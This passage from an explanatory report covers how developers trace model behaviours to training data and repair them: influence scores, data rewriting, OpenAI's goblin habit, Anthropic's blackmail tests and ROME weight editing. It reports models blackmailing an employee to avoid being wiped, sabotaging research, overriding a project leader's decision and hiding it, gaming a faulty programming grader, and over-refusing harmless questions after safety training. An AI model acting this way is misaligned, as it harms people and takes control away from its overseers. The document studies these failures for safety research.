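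Adding data avoids most of this penalty. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens in a final stage of training, which would take about 36 chip-hours, judging by its share of the tokens. They then had to repeat post-training, whose supervised part alone would take around four times as long, and someone had to generate the documents. The total is still a tiny fraction of a full run, and it achieved about nine tenths of the full run's improvement after post-training. Deleting data can't be left until late in training, because the developer has to go back to a version of the model that hasn't yet been trained on the text. If the text is spread through the whole corpus, no such version exists.

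Adding knowledge to a model is easier than removing it, which favours leaving doubtful material out at first. Rathi and Radford found that most of the gains from filtering come early in training, and conclude that a developer could fairly efficiently teach the removed material to a filtered model later. The developer could then offer the complete version to trusted users and the filtered one to the public. The ease of putting knowledge back also makes filtered open models vulnerable.

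### From a corpus to particular documents

The changes described so far involved large categories of text. A developer facing a specific fault, such as the pharmacy assistant's wrong answer about warfarin, would like to find the documents that caused it. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this is possible for simple facts.

The researchers used OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training text and many intermediate versions. They looked for the point in training when the model began to consistently recall a fact, such as which country a town is in. They then went back to the last version before that point, replaced the documents that seemed responsible and repeated that stretch of training. This takes much less computation than training from scratch, and everything else about the run stays the same.

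Replacing documents that mentioned both the town and the country made the model less likely to learn the fact, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always naming the most common answer. To suppress the learning completely, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned *either* name, which in some runs meant over 40% of the text. Results on science exam questions were similar. Replacing the documents that a keyword search ranked as most relevant cut the smaller model's accuracy on one set from 90% to 48%, still well above the 25% it would get by guessing.

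So the obvious documents explained part of the learning, and a long tail of less obvious ones explained the rest. Some of that tail may have acted as a backup, in the sense of the previous section, or the model may have partly learned the facts from earlier text. Either way, deleting the page that states a falsehood may not stop the model from repeating it.

### The influence score, step by step

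Keyword search finds training documents that resemble a model's answer, but those documents may not have produced it. An influence score estimates, without retraining the model, how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Here *z* is the training example and θ is the model's weights. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the example and is large when the model gives low probability to the words that actually follow. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all examples, A(θ), as small as possible. The derivation assumes that training has reached this minimum.

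1. Give the example a small extra weight, ε. Training would now settle on slightly different weights, θ(ε), which minimise A(θ) + ε L(z, θ).
2. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect to the weights, this means ∇A(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, where H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of A changes as the weights move. Rearranging gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), the direction in which the example pulls the weights.
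4. Choose a number f(θ) that stands for the behaviour, such as the average log-probability the model gives to a set of good answers. By the chain rule, the influence score is df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The score is positive if the example's effect on the weights strengthens the behaviour, and negative if it weakens it. H⁻¹ accounts for the other examples, which constrain the weights more in some directions than in others. For a model with billions of weights, H has too many entries to store, so researchers have to approximate it.

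To illustrate the formula, suppose a model is a single number that predicts ten values, with half the squared error as its loss. Training sets it to their average, say 5. H equals 1 here, so if one of the values is 9, its influence on the prediction is 9 − 5 = 4. Deleting that value removes a tenth of the total weight, so the estimated average falls by 0.4, to 4.6. The true new average is 41 ÷ 9, or about 4.56. The estimate is close even though deletion is not an infinitesimal change.

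Changing the 9 to a 1 instead, with the other values unchanged, lowers the average to 4.2. This drop is almost twice the one from deletion because the new value pulls the average down, while deletion only removes the upward pull of the 9.

### Deleting an example, or rewriting it

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in real models, using supervised fine-tuning, in which each example is an instruction with a response. The researchers studied abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They took 300 such questions as their f(θ) and scored every training example in four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

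High-scoring examples included a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, where the response said that a fictional character's number isn't available. Examples with very negative scores included a muddled question about whether two pieces of music are similar, which the response answered confidently but vaguely. The researchers changed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 2.5% of the data, then retrained the model with everything else in the same order.

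According to the scores, doubling the weight of the positive examples or removing the negative ones should make the model abstain more, and the reverse changes should make it abstain less. The actual effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Varying the size of the weight change produced no consistent pattern either. Other researchers had already found that deleting high-influence examples is often no better than deleting random ones, and had begun to doubt the value of the scores.

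Luo and colleagues then kept the same instructions and rewrote the responses. The model abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when they gave an answer. Rewriting worked on examples from both ends of the ranking. Its effects were much larger than those of deleting examples or doubling their weight, and larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples. The effects lasted through training, although in some cases they faded or took time to build up.

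This can happen because the sign of the score, which was supposed to separate helpful examples from harmful ones, depends on the original response, and rewriting replaces that response. The instruction stays the same, and a score far from zero in either direction suggests that training on that instruction affects the behaviour. When the researchers recalculated the scores with abstaining responses, the formerly negative scores became positive.

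Deletion is weaker for the reason given in the invented case, and because large models' training data is more redundant. If thousands of other examples train a model to answer everything confidently, removing a few hundred won't change that behavior. The formula's assumptions also fail. Fine-tuning usually stops before reaching a true minimum, H is an approximation, and removing 2.5% of the data is far from an infinitesimal change.

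Luo and colleagues still got better results by using influence scores to choose which examples to rewrite than by the obvious alternative of choosing those that the model's internal activity marked most clearly as unanswerable. Rewriting the latter to encourage abstention achieved little, probably because many of their responses already abstained. The examples chosen by influence score were related but had more room for improvement.

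The team repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests, in the largest of the four models. On HarmBench, a test of such requests, the unmodified model scored 0.84 for safety. Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples lowered the score slightly, to 0.82. Rewriting the same examples as refusals raised it to 0.86, and rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.42. On another test, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the selected ones, so a large effect doesn't always depend on careful selection.

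The safety gains also came with a drop from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Luo and colleagues suspect that their set of safety questions was too broad and captured refusal in general as well as refusal of harmful requests. The change in abstention had been better targeted, with the largest gains on the kinds of question used to calculate the scores.

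Influence scores are therefore more useful to a developer for choosing which training examples to edit than for choosing which to delete. The developer can start by reading the high-scoring examples, but then has to decide what a good response would be, which is easy for abstention and hard for, say, political balance or tact. The developer also has to retrain the model and compare the result with the same edit made to random examples, because the score doesn't predict how well a rewrite will work.

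### Tools for debugging data

Several groups are trying to make this search easier. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted harmful examples in a larger set of harmless ones, trained models on the mixture and tested which methods could find them. For one model, an average of fewer than 6 of the 100 examples ranked highest by a standard influence function were harmful, compared with over 99 for the researchers' own method. Their method compares each training example with the bad output by looking at the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and the direction in which training would push that activity.

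Planted examples are easy for a similarity-based method to find because they resemble both one another and the bad output. In Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments with facts, which used no planted examples, the relevant documents were far more scattered.

*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to report its own sources. Each dataset gets a label, and the model learns to add the right label to its response whenever a secret marker precedes the prompt. With five datasets, on subjects ranging from medical advice to invented authors, the labels were right about 96% of the time. A separate small classifier was right about 98% of the time, but failed when the answers were single letters, because it had no writing style to recognize. The developer can also put a dataset's label in the prompt, and the model will then refuse almost every question related to that dataset and answer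 the others. This can quickly contain a bad dataset without retraining, but it can't correct the answers, and it works only if the developer set up the labels before training.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a tool meant to catch problems in preference data before training begins. Preference data consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. The tool runs the data through a model and records which internal concepts distinguish the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Goodfire reports that this predicts what training will strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. Goodfire is building the tool into a platform it sells, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

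In a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, the tool found several patterns that the dataset's makers presumably never intended. In some pairs, the preferred response went along with a harmful request because it was framed as a story, and training on the data made models more willing to help with such requests. Goodfire changed the data or the training to prevent this, and kept most of the gain in general ability. Other pairs rewarded lists of links on sensitive subjects. Models trained on them produced many more links, nearly all of them invented, and Goodfire's changes removed only part of the increase. Goodfire thinks the model had learned what helpfulness looks like to a rater, and expects that removing the rest of the increase will take other methods, such as rewriting some of the data.

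## Rewards and post-training: two behaviours traced to their sources and repaired

In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but it is one of the few that a developer has publicly traced to a particular reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause and the repairs.

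### How OpenAI found the reward

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

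The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

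The prompt explained part of this. But mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow such prompts. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs with and without creature words that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

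Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that the reward only seemed to favour creatures because some tasks both prompt mentions of them and earn high scores. The comparison doesn't show that the reward responded to the word "goblin" itself, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. This matters little for the model's training, because the reward reinforced mentions of goblins either way.

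### How the habit spread

A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy responses mentioning goblins tripled from 3% to 9%, the share of other responses mentioning them might also triple, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Rewarding the model under the Nerdy prompt was apparently also changing how it responded without that prompt.

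OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs then amplified the habit. The reward made goblins more common in the text the model wrote during training. Some of this text became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model more likely to mention goblins, so the habit could grow without the reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model. It also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

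The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence for the reward. OpenAI found creature words in the data and saw the habit grow, but it reported no training run without either the reward or the reused text, so the share of goblin mentions that each explains is unknown.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such a habit spreads in two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers containing the word "goblin" under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt set up a distinctive character, the model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others. Even when the training prompt was just the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed largely confined to that prompt.

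The result changed when the researchers first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt, then repeated the training under a character's prompt. After the first round, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. The second round raised this by more than 20 percentage points, to 68.0%, and produced goblins in 72.8% of answers under the character's prompt. Without the first round, training under the character's prompt had added almost nothing under other prompts.

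Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a model has a default character, the helpful assistant it plays without instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes this default would therefore affect behaviour under many prompts. To test this, they measured, before any fine-tuning, how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. The further a prompt moved it, the more closely the habit learned in fine-tuning stayed tied to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

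This fits OpenAI's account if the reused outputs made goblins part of ChatGPT's default style. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples rather than rewards, and their models were far smaller than OpenAI's.

### Repairing the goblin habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Only the retirement has a published before-and-after comparison. Creature mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking once Nerdy was gone, because most of them had come from Nerdy. But the habit remained in the weights. GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

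GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the repairs to the reward and data came too late for it. When employees tried the model in Codex and immediately noticed the goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Codex's code is public, so people found the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the instruction worked.

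Outsiders could confirm the habit more easily than its cause. Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such instruction, and its traffic showed the rise in creature words. But *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from before OpenAI's explanation, reports that simple questions did not reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The post treats this as evidence against the rewards being the cause, but they turned out to be. A habit of using creature words in metaphors may not appear when someone asks for a single word. OpenAI had found it by counting words in ordinary traffic.

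The effect of the data filter is also uncertain. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open model on synthetic records of an AI using tools. Its rate of leaking information in a test rose from 4.6% to about 24%, and filtering the harmful actions out of the records made no meaningful difference. Deleting every mention of goblins may similarly leave the writing style that produced them.

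### Leaving a faulty reward in place

Removing a faulty reward requires finding it first. Zhao and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't. They added a penalty to the training objective:

*total loss = loss on the task + w × divergence from the original model*

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the model before training, and w sets how heavily it is penalised. The researchers measured the divergence without a system prompt but trained the model on the task with one. The penalty therefore discouraged changes to the model's default behaviour, but not changes that appeared only under the training prompt.

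One of the small models was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", but it also mentioned them in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. The penalty cut this rate to 4.5% without weakening the habit under the training prompt.

The team then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks to any solution whose own test function ran without an error. After ordinary training, the model exploited this in 49.8% of its answers. A prompt that told it not to cheat didn't lower the rate, which was 53.6%. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the share of problems solved correctly rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% from ordinary training. A more common penalty, which holds the model near its original behaviour under the training prompt itself, also stopped the cheating,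 but the model solved only 40.7% of the problems correctly.

The faulty reward explains nearly all of the cheating, since the untrained model never cheated, but the researchers stopped the cheating with a penalty and left the reward unchanged. They tested this only on a model with 4 billion weights, and larger models may find exploits that the penalty doesn't discourage.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

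In 2025, Anthropic published tests showing a more serious behaviour, in which models from many developers sometimes seriously harmed people in fictional companies. In the best-known test, the model works as an agent with access to a company's email. In one version, its instructions make serving American interests its main goal. From the emails, it learns that the company's new leadership has other priorities and has approved wiping the model, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can then accept the decision, object to it or threaten to expose Kyle.

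*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of the later repairs, reports that Claude Opus 4, then the company's largest model, chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The models often recognised what they were doing. One wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but then argued that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its goal.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the full technical account, considered three possible causes:

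1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding this kind of behaviour.
2. Claude had picked it up from the rest of its training, such as the training in difficult tasks.
3. The safety training had gaps. Nothing in it resembled this situation, so Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in such a story.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, without the tools that an agent uses to read email or run programs. They think the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

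A related test gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to sabotage cancer research and changed only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high under its own name. This suggests that the safety training applied partly to a character called Claude, and that the model's other ideas about AI were worse.

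In another experiment, Anthropic put a smaller model through a reduced version of its post-training, focused on safety data. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, misbehaviour should have risen.

The case against the second cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues also argue from experiments in which reinforcement learning continued to improve the model's behaviour, but they chose training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the results don't show what training in programming or mathematics does. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* provides a hint, because the company gave a model that kind of training without any safety training. The model's scores improved on most of the conversational tests of alignment, but its blackmail score did not improve.

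The same experiment complicates the third explanation. Before that training, OpenAI gave one copy of the model documents about well-behaved AIs, from Tice and colleagues' dataset, and another copy documents about badly behaved ones. The copy given the bad examples did at least as well on the blackmail test as a model trained on neither set. It should have done worse if models simply act as they expect AIs to act. The good examples worked better than the bad ones. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may make a model more alert to it.

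Nobody has run the direct test, which would be to pretrain Claude again without the science fiction. In the closest experiment, Tice and colleagues filtered the training data of much smaller models, which still made most of the misaligned choices.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious repair of training Claude Sonnet 4 on good behaviour in scenarios like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, each offering the AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to take it. Training on these transcripts reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

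The team then gave the model extra instructions for generating the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to object to unjust rules without breaking them. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI declined the unethical option in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new set it was more likely to explain why. In one new transcript, an AI under unfair evaluation refused to alter its performance data because that would be falsifying records, and planned to tell the humans what was wrong with the evaluation. Training on responses like this reduced the rate to about 3%.

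The most efficient data looked nothing like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences act on more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to name a figure, asks what went wrong when an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead.

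| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Per million tokens, the advice removed about 7 percentage points of misbehaviour, while the larger set of refusals removed about a quarter of a point. This comparison leaves out the careful preparation that the advice needed. In the last step, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data, so the quality of the answers mattered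 much more than the subject of the conversations.

### Documents and stories

If Claude's expectations about AI came from pretraining, text that resembles pretraining data might correct them. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on this material and then gave it some ordinary conversational training. A large set of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The 19% isn't comparable with the 22% in the table, because this model had not been through Claude's full post-training and the 19% covers only blackmail.

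The documents weren't about blackmail, and many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly. Adding about 12,000 such stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the emphasis on calm and healthy boundaries mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well. The blackmail rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens, over a hundred times the size of the advice set.

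The team also addressed the gap in the safety training. It took existing conversations in which users made harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and varied the system prompts. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these conversations improved the test results somewhat faster. The improvements from the different methods added to one another.

The effect of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, with the better-behaved versions of a small model keeping their lead. But this training was for harmlessness, which made it an easy test of persistence. OpenAI's experiment was a harder test, and the effect mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI also used a different set of documents, consisting only of Tice and colleagues' fictional scenarios.

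### Why training on the test can hide the problem

A blackmail test is useful mainly because a developer can learn from it about situations nobody has tested. Suppose one weakness makes a model misbehave in twenty kinds of situation, and a developer tests one of them. Before any repair, a bad score is evidence that the model may also misbehave in the other nineteen. If the developer then trains the model on hundreds of variations of the tested situation, the score may fall to zero while the model still misbehaves in the others. The developer could then no longer tell from the score that most of the problem remains.

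At Anthropic, training on test-like scenarios similarly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a broader assessment that the team had kept separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best on an older version of the broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

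Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score means little, because it was one of two models trained on scenarios like those in the test.

Publishing a test can also spoil it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the published blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and none took the harmful action. The researchers think developers' training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long, and call for harder, less familiar ones. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios.

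*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures. In one simulation, the project leader at a research laboratory has overruled an AI assistant's objection to an experiment that would interfere with another model's ability to report on itself. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models told the team each time, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its actions in 11 of its 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, partly by experimenting on Opus 4.5, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or predict how often this happens in real use. They do show that a model with a perfect score on blackmail can still override people in other ways.

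### Outside tests of the repairs

OpenAI and Anthropic were both reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't inspect the rewards or rerun the training. They can still try the same ideas on open models. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) did this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* for Anthropic's claim that models learn more from reasons than from examples.

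The researchers trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it about other subjects. When trained on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training response began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. This supports Anthropic's explanation, but an irrelevant opening sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%, and they can't explain why. Some of the benefit that Anthropic attributes to reasons may also come from something else about the rewritten responses.

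The two researchers also looked at side effects and persistence, using a larger open model that another team had trained on responses written by Claude that expressed a philosophy of accepting impermanence. This training made the model less likely, in simulated tests, to kill someone or copy itself elsewhere. Its score on difficult science questions fell, apparently because another model had written the responses. Mixing in ordinary answers that the model had written itself recovered most of the loss.

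Further training on harmless, unrelated examples then undid up to 88% of the improvement in behaviour. The loss was at most 39% in a version trained first on documents about the philosophy and then on the example responses. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that documents can make a correction last longer even when examples are the more efficient way to achieve it.

### What the diagnosis was good for

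Neither company removed the original cause from the model that had the problem. OpenAI used a prompt to suppress a habit that GPT-5.5 had acquired in training. Anthropic, if its diagnosis is right, used later training to correct expectations that came from pretraining. Writing the goblin instruction required no knowledge of the cause, and training on examples of refusal was an obvious response to blackmail. Even the design of the advice data was based more on experiments with the quality of responses than on the theory about science fiction.

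The diagnosis mattered more for judging whether the problem would return. A reward acts every time a developer uses it, so OpenAI could have written a new instruction for each model while its training kept producing creatures. Pretraining text acts only once, so a correction added afterwards doesn't have to compete with it again, although other training may wear the correction away. Ruling out a faulty reward was therefore important for Anthropic's choice of repair. If post-training had been rewarding blackmail, the documents and good advice would have had to counteract that reward in every run.

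Synthetic documents seem to work poorly against an active reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use them to stop a model that learned to cheat on its rewards from becoming misaligned in other ways. The same method could create a new association, however. When the documents described reward cheats as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that later learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers. The researchers suspect that documents are better at forming an association than at breaking an existing one. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating.

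## Editing the weights where a fact is located

Editing changes chosen weights in a model directly, rather than through the examples and rewards used in post-training. If the pharmacy assistant's developer could find the weights behind the assistant's wrong answer about warfarin, they might be able to use a small calculation to replace that answer without another round of training. The best-known editing method started from the assumption that the weights to change are the ones that store the fact.

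### Causal tracing on one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way of finding where a model recalls a fact, called causal tracing. They worked with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". Tracing this fact takes three runs:

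1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record its internal activity at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and probably gets the city wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the activity from the clean run. The later layers then carry on from there.

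The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the answer's probability was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one layer raised that probability to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer produces a map of where the answer can be recovered.

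Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer's activity at the last token of the subject's name ("Needle") recovered up to 8.7 of those points on average. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At that last token, most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that, once the model has read a subject's whole name, these parts recall what it has learned about that subject.

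### The rank-one edit

To test this conclusion, they tried to change a fact at the place they had found. They treated one of the matrices in a feed-forward part, W, as a lookup table. The table receives a list of numbers that stands for the subject, the key *k*, and returns another list that stands for what the model recalls about it, the value W*k*. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

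1. Find the key by averaging the activity at the last token of "Space Needle" over a number of short texts that end with the name.
2. Search for a value *v* that makes the model continue with "Paris" but changes as little as possible about what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns *v* for *k*:

*new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)*

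Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *v*. For any other key *q*, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, so a key for which this product is zero keeps its old value. C records which keys usually occur in Wikipedia text, and its inverse limits the change along the most heavily used directions. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) because the edit adds a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

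ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for testing edits. The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in practically every case and in 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the new statements just as reliably but lowered the score for similar subjects to 40%. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as it had before.

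Each edit also changes only one fact, in one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for a famous landmark in Seattle. ROME was meant as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way of maintaining them.

### Testing the assumption fact by fact

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and found that it carried over to paraphrases best in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were largest. They took this as support for their account, but they were comparing averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing effects also match editing success for individual facts. If so, when tracing places one fact in layer 17 and another in layer 5, an edit at layer 17 should work better on the first.

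They chose 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, already stated correctly. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers. For example, one edit changed the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

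The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer. At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

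The 94.7% is a share of variation, and it depends on which layers the researchers included. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the figure probably reflects the failures at the last layer more than small differences between the other layers. At layer 6 the average was 99%, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, another dataset, another model and editing methods that failed more often. They also tried a method that deletes a layer's activity instead of restoring it as tracing does, and it didn't predict success either.

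### Why restoring a fact differs from overwriting it

Tracing and editing do different things to the model, so Hase and colleagues changed the editing task step by step to make it more like tracing. In one version, the edit had to produce the answer the model gave when noise was added to the subject. In others, it had to erase the true answer or make the model more confident of it. Tracing remained nearly useless, even for erasing a fact, where one would expect the fact's location to help.

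The exception was a task called fact forcing, which adds noise to the subject, as in tracing, and edits the weights so that the model gives the true answer anyway. When the edit was done by fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance than the layer alone, compared with at most 1.5% in the other tasks. The relationship is real but small, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. The task also has no practical use, since a developer wants to correct the answers to ordinary prompts.

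Hase and colleagues base their explanation on the way information builds up across a model's layers. Suppose that tracing places "Spain" in layers 16 to 20. An edit at layer 6 can add a signal for "Sweden" strong enough to outweigh what the later layers contribute. Restoration finds where the activity carries enough information to recover the old answer, but an edit can work anywhere that lets it override that answer. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They offer this as a hypothesis, and it leaves a puzzle, because rearranging a model's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that the place where information enters should matter.

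If the hypothesis is right, tracing can correctly identify the layers with the most explanatory importance for a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit.

### One good layer for every fact

If the best layer hardly depends on the fact, a developer needs to find it only once for each model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* by editing every fact at every layer, using three models and five datasets. The single layer that did best overall, which they call a golden layer, usually scored within a few percentage points of the layers chosen fact by fact. In one of the worst cases, a set of biographies with GPT-2 XL, the golden layer scored 83%, the layers chosen fact by fact scored 89%, and the layer chosen by tracing scored 69%.

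Golden layers differed between models but not much between datasets. Testing the edits on a tenth of a dataset usually identified a layer that did about as well on the rest. Datta and colleagues also found a shortcut that compares how training on the old answer and on the new one would change a layer's weights. It was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, but on the biographies it selected a layer that scored only 75%.

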